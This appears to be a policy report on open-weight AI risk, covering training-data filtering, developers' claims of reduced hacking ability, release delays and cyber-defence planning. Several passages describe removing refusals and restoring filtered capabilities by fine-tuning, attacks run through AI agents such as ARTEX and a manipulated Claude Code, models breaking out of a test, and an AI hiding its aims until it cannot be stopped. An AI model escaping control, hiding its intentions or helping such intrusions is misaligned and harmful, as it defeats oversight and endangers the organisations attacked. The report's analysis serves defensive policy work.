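That is a large improvement, but from a very low base. Three hundred million tokens is about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computation would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect suitable text to be harder to get. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer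 expertise. This obstacle is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody knows how good an attacker's text would have to be.

Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 specialist questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract came before the question. A model with a search tool could presumably find some of what the filter had removed, although the researchers point out that a person could use the same tool without the model. Adding unlearning to the filtered models made them worse at using text supplied in the prompt. No combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

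The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, because they expected wrong facts to be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

### Tests since then

Later experiments support the main result, but none of those described here used a language model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is about 400 times that size. Maiwald and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026, on models of up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters respectively, which both found that filtering removes more from larger models. The second study confined the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer could cut out before release. The developer could then give the complete model to vetted users and publish the reduced one, which would suit the tiered release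 that Özcan and colleagues propose.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as a chatbot's model learns from words. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The team trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, restoring the largest model's lost performance cost under $80 in computing time. Most of the relevant data is public, so for these models an attacker would not face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues are counting on.

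Restoring one of the lost abilities took between 32 and 83 times as much computation in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 150-million-parameter model, which is a twentieth of the size. If anything like this held for models hundreds of times larger, retraining would become expensive. But the team trained only one model of each kind, and nobody has tested the trend at that scale.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered text and interrupted the training with steps that made it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This is the most promising recent result, but it is still a small one. If the same factor applied to the model in *Deep Ignorance*, the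 computing bill for that fine-tuning would rise from under $100 to under $2,000.

### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot claim

In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported that three of China's largest AI developers had released models with reduced hacking ability, and linked this to the government's draft export rules. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot announced its model eight days after the draft appeared, far too soon for the company to have filtered the data and trained the model in response.

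| Developer and model | What the developer says it removed | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber-related text and practice tasks | Its own test, with and without the measures |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Text on building exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing | No test result in the launch coverage |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Data on offensive hacking, but not on finding and fixing flaws | A review by its own experts |

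Alibaba's claim, reported in ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026), is the hardest to assess and for now the least important here, because Qwen4-Max is closed. The company used special datasets and further training after the main run to address chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. The further training may be adequate for a model that Alibaba hosts itself, but it would protect much less in the smaller open versions that the company has promised.

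Tencent's filtering of cybersecurity data from Hy4's training set matters more because the model is open-weight. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists what the company removed but gives no figure for the effect of removing it.

Only Moonshot gave a number to support its claim. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If the test is sound, the measures meaningfully reduced the model's hacking ability, but no outsider has verified the result. The reduction may also matter little to an attacker who is willing to try again. If the model's failures were random, at least one of two attempts at a task would succeed about 96% of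 the time.

K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard as long as some closed model is better at hacking, even if it gives attackers more capability than any model they could download before.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot's filter covered those later stages, so the model probably kept whatever it had learned about hacking in the first stage. This makes the filter a weaker safeguard than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models didn't see the material at any stage. Moonshot's comparison also covers the model as released and doesn't measure how much fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

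### Why hacking is harder to remove than pathogen knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Knowledge of how to handle a particular virus is of the first kind, and a model can explain photosynthesis or summarise a cancer trial without it. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, removing material on some families of viruses had little effect on what the model learned about the others, so in that case filtering could separate even closely related subjects.

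Hacking uses mostly the same skills as programming. To fix a bug, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out which input makes it misbehave, and run it to check. An attacker does the same and then exploits the bug. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from security fixes, and every good coding model must be able to read a fix and see what it changes. A model's developer can remove manuals on building exploits from the training data, but can't take out debugging without ruining the product.

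Modern models also learn by practice, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success, so the model can discover techniques that its training data doesn't describe. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found security research mixed into both its later training text and its practice tasks, though no one had set out to include it. Customers also want models to do some security work. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the page for an early version of Hy4, advertises training data built with the company's own security experts.

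Alibaba's line between finding flaws and exploiting them is probably the best one available. A model that finds flaws but struggles to exploit them is more useful to a defender, who only needs to fix them, than to an attacker. But it still does part of the attacker's work. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

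### What a regulator could ask for

Transformer complains that developers decide by themselves whether a model is safe to publish, with no shared standard. For a model whose developer relies on safeguards in the weights, a regulator could require five things before publication:

1. **A description of the filter.** The developer says what it removed, at which stages of training, and how often the filter made mistakes. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave these details.
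2. **A comparison with an unfiltered twin.** Moonshot has done this for later training. Training a second flagship from scratch would cost too much, so for the first stage a developer could use a series of smaller pairs.
3. **An outside attempt to restore the capability.** Independent testers get the weights and a fixed budget, try many settings, and report what they spent on computing, data and expert time. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is a partial model for this, though OpenAI ran it in-house.
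4. **A test with help.** The testers give the model search tools and relevant documents, as a real user would.
5. **Evidence that ordinary skills survive.** Otherwise the developer may have made the model safer only by making it worse at everything.

The timetable is realistic for at least some of this, since AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out. Retraining tests would take longer.

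Testing can't prove that a safeguard is permanent. A failed attempt to remove it shows only that those testers couldn't do so with that budget, and somebody may find a cheaper way later. Regulators would do better to ask whether restoring the capability costs more than getting it elsewhere. A filter that takes $50,000 and a trained biologist to undo is worth much only if no public model already offers the same help.

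Rules of this kind would not bind a developer in another country. Hedlin suggests that the American government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. The tests above could serve as the safety criteria. Hedlin also wants the United States to share new safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

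### What removable safeguards are still good for

Refusals deter people who are curious, impulsive or unskilled, the opportunists who mattered so much in Commey's simulation. That protection weakens once somebody shares a version of the model without refusals, because a casual user can then find it with a search and doesn't need to know how to remove them. Transformer reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of open-weight models, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

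A copy of a model with its refusals removed is most useful to casual users if it is small enough to run at home. Most people will use a model as large as Kimi K3 through a hosting company, which can keep the original refusals, add its own filters and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Refusals can therefore still stop much casual misuse of the largest models, as long as hosting companies don't offer versions without them.

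## Planning for capabilities that will spread

Removable safeguards and leaky restrictions delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but don't prevent it. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner argues that governments should build defences during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. This works only if the defences are ready before the buffer ends, which may not be possible for some dangers.

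### Why permanent denial needs ever more control

Toner agrees with supporters of strict control that AI could make very harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She rejects only their conclusion that governments must keep models that capable out of reach indefinitely.

She asks the reader to imagine that technical advances kept reducing how much uranium a small nuclear weapon needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors could monitor large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would reach more people every year and still work less well. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but controls on a fixed AI capability face the same problem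 because models with that capability keep getting cheaper to reproduce.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht is less sure that control would fail. AI depends on large data centres and on chips that governments can regulate, and a state could use its most advanced models to watch for imitators. Leicht dislikes this because it would concentrate power in intelligence agencies and political appointees. If he is right, permanent denial may be more achievable than Toner thinks, but it would be just as intrusive. It would also require China's cooperation, or some way of controlling Chinese developers without it.

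### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

The buffer for preparation begins when forecasters can say clearly what attackers will soon be able to do. AISI uses "preparation time" more narrowly, for the gap between closed and open models, but with a good forecast, preparation can begin before any model has the capability.

Better forecasting is therefore one way to lengthen the buffer. Toner praises AI companies' trials measuring how much a model helps people with tasks related to biological weapons. In 2025, she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help.

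The other way is to delay open release for a limited time. Toner thinks many people who argue publicly for nonproliferation really want this, and would be satisfied with a year or two. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favours a lag of that length. If open models caught up, the post would require a "responsible disclosure" period, in which people could build the model into their defences before its developer published the weights. The post describes this lag as the status quo, but that was no longer true in 2026.

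When open-weight models lag the best closed models by only a few months, restrictions can add little time, so how defenders use that time matters more. An attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, no matter how far ahead the best closed model is. An American lead therefore protects a hospital only if somebody uses the better model to find and fix the hospital's weaknesses. Governments should plan for foreign developers to determine when capabilities spread, rather than assume that American companies and officials will.

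This is a strong case for funding defences, but delay can still be useful. Two extra months matter a great deal if an important defence can be finished in that time.

### Avoiding, withstanding and repairing harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Restrictions act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three.

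Bernardi and colleagues use the running example of a criminal who uses a language model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, and the state can deter it with a credible threat of punishment. They call this avoidance. Defence stops the attempt from succeeding, for instance by training staff and giving very few people access to the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal has got in. For example, the company might keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer can't trust the stolen files.

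The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists absorption, which means keeping essential services running during a shock, as a separate category. Backup power for hospitals fits this definition, although Bernardi and colleagues list it as a remedy.

Several imperfect measures can together greatly reduce harm. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success, the total harm falls to an eighth. This holds only if the measures work independently, and a power cut, for example, might disable all three.

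The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents adaptation as a way past the dispute over open release, because neither side has strong evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. A tested backup is useful whichever it favours. But adaptation doesn't settle the dispute when a defence isn't ready, because somebody then has to decide whether to delay the release.

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure the results. They define resilience as the capacity to do this. Carrying out responses can be slow. Governments took decades to act on the harms of smoking after these were widely understood, and AI leaves much less time to act.

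### A timetable in months

These ideas can be combined into a procedure:

1. Name the capability as a fixed level, and say who would misuse it.
2. Estimate when open-weight models will have it, with an early date as well as a likely one.
3. List the defences that would avoid, withstand or repair the harm.
4. Estimate how long each would take to protect most of the people at risk, including time for hiring, legislation and installation.
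5. Fund the defences that fit, and start the slowest of them first.
6. Work out how many months the others lack, and delay release only if those months matter and the government can actually obtain them.

In the illustrative timetable below, a closed model first shows the capability in month 0. Forecasters predicted this six months earlier, and an open-weight model is likely to match it in month 6. A restriction could delay that until month 9.

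| Defence | Time needed | Ready if work starts at the forecast | Ready if work starts in month 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and emergency contacts | 2 months | Month −4 | Month 2 | Fund |
| Repairs using the closed model | 5 months | Month 5, as work must wait for the model | Month 5 | Fund, and give defenders access at once |
| Backups and recovery drills | 10 months | Month 4 | Month 10 | Fund at the forecast |
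| New legal checks on buyers of a key material | 14 months | Month 8 | Month 14 | Fund at the forecast, and seek a delay |
| Replacement of old equipment | 36 months | Month 30 | Month 36 | Start with the most exposed sites |

If work starts in month 0, two of the five defences are ready by month 6. The three-month delay alone doesn't add a third, because the backups still miss the new date by a month. Starting work when the forecast is made gets three defences ready without any delay, and combining the early start with the delay gets four ready. The early start also doesn't burden the model's legitimate users, though some of the money will be spent preparing for forecasts that turn out wrong.

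The old equipment would stay exposed for 24 months without the delay and 21 with it. Sparing people three months of attacks may be worthwhile, but a government shouldn't present such a delay as a solution when it removes only an eighth of the exposure.

Delay is more valuable if the open model arrives early. Suppose it arrives in month 3 and work began when the forecast was made. Only the warnings would be ready by then. The backups would be finished one month after the release and the repairs two months after, so a three-month delay would leave time for both. Such an early arrival is realistic, since Kimi K3 followed Mythos Preview almost that quickly. But Washington alone could not have obtained that delay from a Chinese company. When a government can't control the release, it has to make up the time by working faster or spending more on remedies.

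A Chinese proposal applies similar reasoning to release decisions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai propose that developers consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what a skilled team could make it do by modifying it, and how much harm society can absorb. A release would be unacceptable when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish in January could therefore be acceptable in June if society has become better able to absorb the harm.

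Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 followed part of this scheme. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers got access next, and the weights came last. However, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks, which would be too short for even the quickest defence in the table.

Tse and colleagues judge resilience holistically and give no numerical scale for it. They also write of the "receiving society", but published weights reach every society on the same day, including those with the weakest defences. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to start measuring resilience. The assessor first defines the outcome, such as resilience to a particular forecast shock, and then identifies the capacities that should influence it. A government needs an even narrower measure for the timetable, such as the share of water companies that have restored their systems from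 a backup in the past year.

### When the buffer is too short

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international turmoil.

Faster progress won't necessarily shorten the release lag. If open and closed developers both speed up, the lag may stay at five months while three dangerous capabilities arrive in a year instead of one. The forecasting part of the buffer is more likely to shrink, because sudden jumps in capability are hard to foresee. A ministry that sets its budget once a year can't respond to a five-month warning unless it already has money in reserve and legal authority to spend it.

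The buffer can also disappear. Toner notes that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. It would be too late to delay their release, and a government that watched only for new models would miss the change. Governments should therefore retest old open-weight models whenever the software around them improves significantly.

If several threats arrived at once, the same people would have to respond to all of them. A team that needs five months for each of three jobs can finish any one of them within a six-month buffer, but doing all three in turn would take 15 months. Project Glasswing's volunteer maintainers had this problem even with a single kind of threat. Measures that help against many dangers, such as tested backups and emergency communications, should usually come before measures that help against only one.

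The cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe works only if a society can measure what went wrong and try again. Some harms are too large for that, and they acknowledge that some damage may be permanent. For a danger like an engineered pandemic, planners should prepare for the early arrival date, test defences through exercises, and accept weaker evidence as grounds for a longer delay. This caution would burden legitimate users, perhaps for a danger that never appears.

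### Loss of control in open models

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She excludes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't correct or stop it. She has much less confidence that societies can adapt to that, because they have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Pessimists argue that nobody has a plan for this danger in open models. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a system wants to control it and will take basic precautions, but some users of open-weight models won't. In 2023 an anonymous developer told an early AI agent to destroy humanity. The agent achieved nothing, but a similar user could one day have a far more capable model.

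Several things would all have to go right to stop such a model before its release. A closed developer would have to notice the danger in its own systems and report it. Researchers would have to agree that the evidence was serious. Every developer near the frontier would then have to stop publishing weights, since anyone can copy a set once it is released, and governments would have to enforce this worldwide within months. If the weights had already leaked, enforcement might require more surveillance than most people would accept.

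Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that reliable closed models would give about six months' warning and keep an advantage afterwards. But he writes that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably act as people intend. If that remains true, a closed model may be the first to escape control, and the six months' warning won't help.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about public warnings. The public found out that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test, but the victim was another company, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole matter secret. A similar event inside a developer's own network might stay secret. A public warning also doesn't produce a defence by itself, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the month after the attack.

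Open models may add less to this risk than the pessimists fear. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* argues that a rogue model would gain little power by spreading across the internet, and that AI systems inside influential institutions are a greater worry. The largest models also need many chips, which makes them harder to run unnoticed. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if that changes. Their account of the evidence is fair, but Z.ai has an interest in the conclusion, and the first good evidence might come from a serious accident.

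Adaptation can do more about a slower kind of loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues consider companies, governments and armies that gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulators could forbid handing over decisions in certain roles until a system has proved trustworthy, require human approval, protect whistleblowers, and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions. These rules apply equally to open and closed models, and a government can add them to the timetable with its other defences. They would do little against a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it.

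### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander advises waiting for a first, limited disaster before seeking a ban, based on how the public reacted to the September 11 attacks and Covid. He makes an exception for dangers where waiting would be too late, such as an AI takeover, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win. He would still wait in the case of hacking, because society would survive the first wave and respond, even though it might cost billions of dollars.

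Leicht agrees that governments will act once the danger is visible, but expects them to act badly. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after September 11 and which gave the executive more power. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June suggests that AI policy can follow the same pattern. Leicht expects officials to overreach, retreat under criticism, and keep some of the new powers. Waiting until the danger is visible may therefore make action possible but good policy less likely.

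Biological attacks are the hardest case for Alexander. He points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But the worst attack is the one that matters here, and the median is a poor guide to how bad it could be. His plan also depends on someone attempting an attack after AI reaches the first level and before it reaches the second.

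If attempts occur at random at an average rate of *a* per year, and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of no attempt at all is

e^(−aT).

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of having no small biological attack as a warning is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. With three attempts a year, it falls to 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and the higher frequency would support his argument by making a warning more likely. Nobody knows how frequent attempts would be or how long the interval would last. For an attack to serve as a warning, investigators would also have to recognise that AI had helped, and a failed attack that killed nobody might not alarm anyone.

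Alexander adds that hacking alone will get people's attention. It probably will, but a government panicking about hacking may write rules that cover hacking skills but not biology.

His political argument is also about bans, and most defences don't require a ban. A government can fund backups and disease monitoring now without a fight over open weights. It can also draft an emergency law in advance, limited to named capabilities, with a stated trigger and an expiry date. Leicht wants Congress to pass at least a minimal AI law soon for a similar reason, so that the law already limits officials' power to some extent when the first disaster comes.

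## Preparing defences against cyber-attack

Attackers already use AI models with public weights in real intrusions, so defenders have less time left to prepare. Many of the recorded attacks relied on old flaws and stolen keys that the victims could have dealt with years earlier. Installing fixes is usually the slowest part of defence, and AI has done little to speed it up.

### What attackers have done with AI

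*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a Chinese espionage group that carried out attacks with a DeepSeek model and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in eleven days. They included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms.

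The models worked inside ARTEX, a program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), people picked the targets and goals, and the model chose which commands to run. The operator also stepped in at decision points and sometimes supplied stolen material. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing authentication keys that the body had probably never changed. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. It then found network settings in a user's sent mail and combined them with a key from another leak to reach the internal network.

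CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 140 compromised targets, but this includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that human intruders typically issue up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (quoted in Kapko, 2026). He saw nothing new in the attacks apart from their speed and scale.

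In a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, AI sped up the attackers' work after they had broken in. Kaspersky, another security company, found that the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed an AI agent, it mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it copied passwords from several machines and exported a database in less than an hour.

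It isn't clear how much the DeepSeek campaign depended on open weights. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) doesn't say whether the group ran a downloaded copy or paid for DeepSeek's hosted service. If the group used the service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account, though it could then have moved to a downloaded copy.

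Attackers have misused closed models in much the same way. In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into attacking roughly 30 organisations, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes an earlier case in which one operator used Claude Code and DeepSeek together in four countries. Attackers can also abuse the AI systems that companies already pay for. CrowdStrike (2026) describes one such campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes.

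Open models still have advantages for attackers. Analysts at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap, adaptable and weakly guarded (The Straits Times, *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). Western models were "highly sought-after", but their safeguards took more effort to bypass. TeamT5 said state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, although AI may not have caused the whole increase. The firm had seen no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, probably because K3 costs too much to run. Defenders therefore shouldn't wait for the best open model to become dangerous, since a weaker, cheaper one may be good enough for attackers.

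ARTEX would still be available if models were restricted. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. The tool's documentation suggests that it can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A Google researcher quoted in the article had so far seen no evidence of hacking without a human in charge.

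### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix and distribute it. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the fix.

AI has shortened the stage of finding flaws more than any other. Nobody publishes a standard measure of how long it takes to find one, partly because a flaw can go unnoticed for decades. But Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview shows that a strong model can uncover many at once.

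**Confirming** candidate flaws is now a bottleneck. If Anthropic's reviewers started in April on the candidates from its open-source scan, they checked about 1,000 a month. At that rate, the roughly 23,000 left in October would take them nearly two more years.

The open-source maintainers who patched serious flaws found in that scan took two weeks on average. AI can draft a fix much faster, but someone still has to check that the fix doesn't break anything else.

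How soon a software maker distributes a fix depends mostly on its release schedule. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, so a finished fix waits about 15 days on average. Makers can issue urgent fixes sooner.

Organisations are installing patches more slowly, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which has the best figures. They took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, as CyberScoop reports. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs, since most of the listed flaws remained at least partly open.

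AI probably didn't cause most of this deterioration. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says Verizon's study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the strongest open-weight models were released. Verizon blames the growing difficulty of keeping up with patches more than AI-assisted attacks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

Attackers, meanwhile, have become much faster. Google estimates the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the fix was released. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used secretly for months could lower it considerably,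 so it doesn't mean that every new fix comes a week late.

### Two timetables

The table compares a mail server in an ordinary business with a controller that runs pumps in a water plant. Day 0 is the day the makers of both products get a closed model that can find the flaw.

| Stage | Mail server | Water-plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 14 days | 30 days |
| Confirm it | 7 days | 30 days |
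| Write and test the fix | 14 days | 60 days |
| Distribute it | 15 days | 30 days |
| Install it | 43 days | 183 days |
| **Total** | **93 days** | **333 days** |

The server's first two figures are assumptions, and its last three come from the measurements above. The controller's figures are all assumptions, based on a plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year, so a fix waits six months on average.

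An open-weight model that trails by four to seven months would be able to find the same flaw between day 122 and day 213. The typical mail server is ready at least 29 days before then, but the controller is not ready until 120 to 211 days after the model could find the flaw. Even if AI reduced the time for finding, confirming and fixing the flaw to zero, the controller would still need 213 days, the full seven months.

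The server's margin is misleading, though, because its maker publishes the fix on day 50, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, and Chinese groups began exploiting the React2Shell flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure in December 2025, even though the fix came out at the same time (Infosecurity Magazine, *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*). If attackers are ready on day 51, the typical server is exposed for 42 days, compared with 182 for the controller.

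The release lag therefore protects systems from a flaw only while the flaw stays secret. After that, protection depends on how fast people install the fix. If the server updated itself within three days of publication, its exposure would fall from 42 days to two.

### What to pay for

**Automatic updates** are the best first step for ordinary software. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes a group that kept exploiting a flaw in the popular file-compression program WinRAR for months because the program doesn't update itself. The main drawback is the risk of a bad update. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Attackers can also insert malicious code into an update, as Trend Micro reports North Korean groups did with a widely used software package in 2026. Software makers can reduce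 the risk from faulty updates by sending each one to a small share of machines first and watching them for a day, but this works less well against malicious updates that hide their effects.

**AI-assisted review of open-source code** costs little per flaw. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Real flaws are often harder than planted ones, but even a hundred times that cost, about $15,000, is far less than the damage a flaw in a common library can cause. The reviewers should deliver a tested fix with each report, because Project Glasswing showed that volunteers can't handle thousands of reports on their own.

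**Funding for maintainers** addresses that bottleneck directly. Paying for half of one engineer's time on each of 1,000 important projects would cost a government $100 million a year, assuming a full-time engineer costs $200,000. New engineers need time to learn an old program well, so the funding should start before the reports arrive and go to existing maintainers where they want it.

**Memory-safe rewriting** moves software from older languages such as C to languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. In these errors, a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can use them to take control. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. That took five years, which is too slow for a seven-month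 deadline. It also wouldn't have protected the Greek government body, whose problem was old keys.

**Replacing unsupported equipment** is slow and expensive, so organisations have to decide what to replace first. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that espionage groups target routers and the devices that let staff connect from outside, because these usually lack tools to detect intruders. An organisation can replace an old router far more cheaply than a plant's control system. It can also take old equipment off the public internet while it waits for a replacement. Trend Micro reports that in 2026 Iranian-aligned groups tampered with fuel-tank gauges at American sites through equipment the owners had left exposed online.

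**Support for hospitals and utilities** has to include staff as well as equipment, because somebody has to install security fixes. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked computers, disrupted English hospitals in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix. The British government later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. In its 2025 budget, the Biden administration asked Congress for $800 million to help about 2,000 hospitals with basic security, or about $400,000 each. A small water company could share a security team with its neighbours, which would be cheaper than hiring its own and would give it help at night.

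**Recovery plans** work whichever flaw the attacker used. Google Cloud says modern ransomware, which locks an organisation's systems until it pays, forces victims to choose between paying and rebuilding. An organisation that keeps backups out of the attacker's reach, and has practised restoring them, can rebuild much sooner. This mostly takes storage and several days of staff time a year. Backups don't help against espionage, because they can't make a stolen document secret again.

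An organisation with little money should first change old passwords and keys, switch on automatic updates, disconnect exposed equipment and test its backups. It can do most of this within four months. Patching alone would leave large gaps, since attackers started only 31% of breaches by exploiting a flaw, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. But patching is still worthwhile, because a good deal of AI-assisted crime depends on old flaws. CyberInsider describes a group tracked by Cisco's researchers that used two Linux flaws from 2021 and 2022, although fixes for both had been available for years.

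### Does AI favour attack or defence?

In the long run, defenders have some advantages. A software maker has the source code, can scan it before release, and can remove a flaw for every customer with one fix. If makers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers will eventually find fewer.

During the transition, finding flaws faster can make things worse. If λ fixes arrive each month and each waits W months before an organisation installs it, the average number still waiting is

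L = λW.

An organisation that receives ten fixes a month and takes 43 days to install each one has about 14 outstanding at any time. If AI triples the number of fixes and the delay stays the same, it has 42. To get back to 14, it would have to install each fix within about two weeks. Attackers can also use each outstanding fix to learn how to exploit the flaw it repairs, so better discovery of flaws helps only organisations that can keep up with the fixes.

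The long-run argument depends on whether the supply of software flaws shrinks. Pessimists can point out that AI also helps people write far more software, which brings new flaws. Researchers could test this by scanning successive versions of the same product with the same model and counting the serious flaws in each. A steady fall over a year or two would support the optimists. Even then, attackers could exploit reused passwords and trick people with convincing emails.

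Monitoring may help defenders more than the current tests suggest. An intruder who sends 1,500 commands an hour leaves many more traces than one who sends 40. But defenders have to react quickly. According to iTnews, Microsoft found that another group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, so an alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late. Software can lock a suspicious account within seconds, though it will occasionally lock out a legitimate user, such as a doctor or an engineer.

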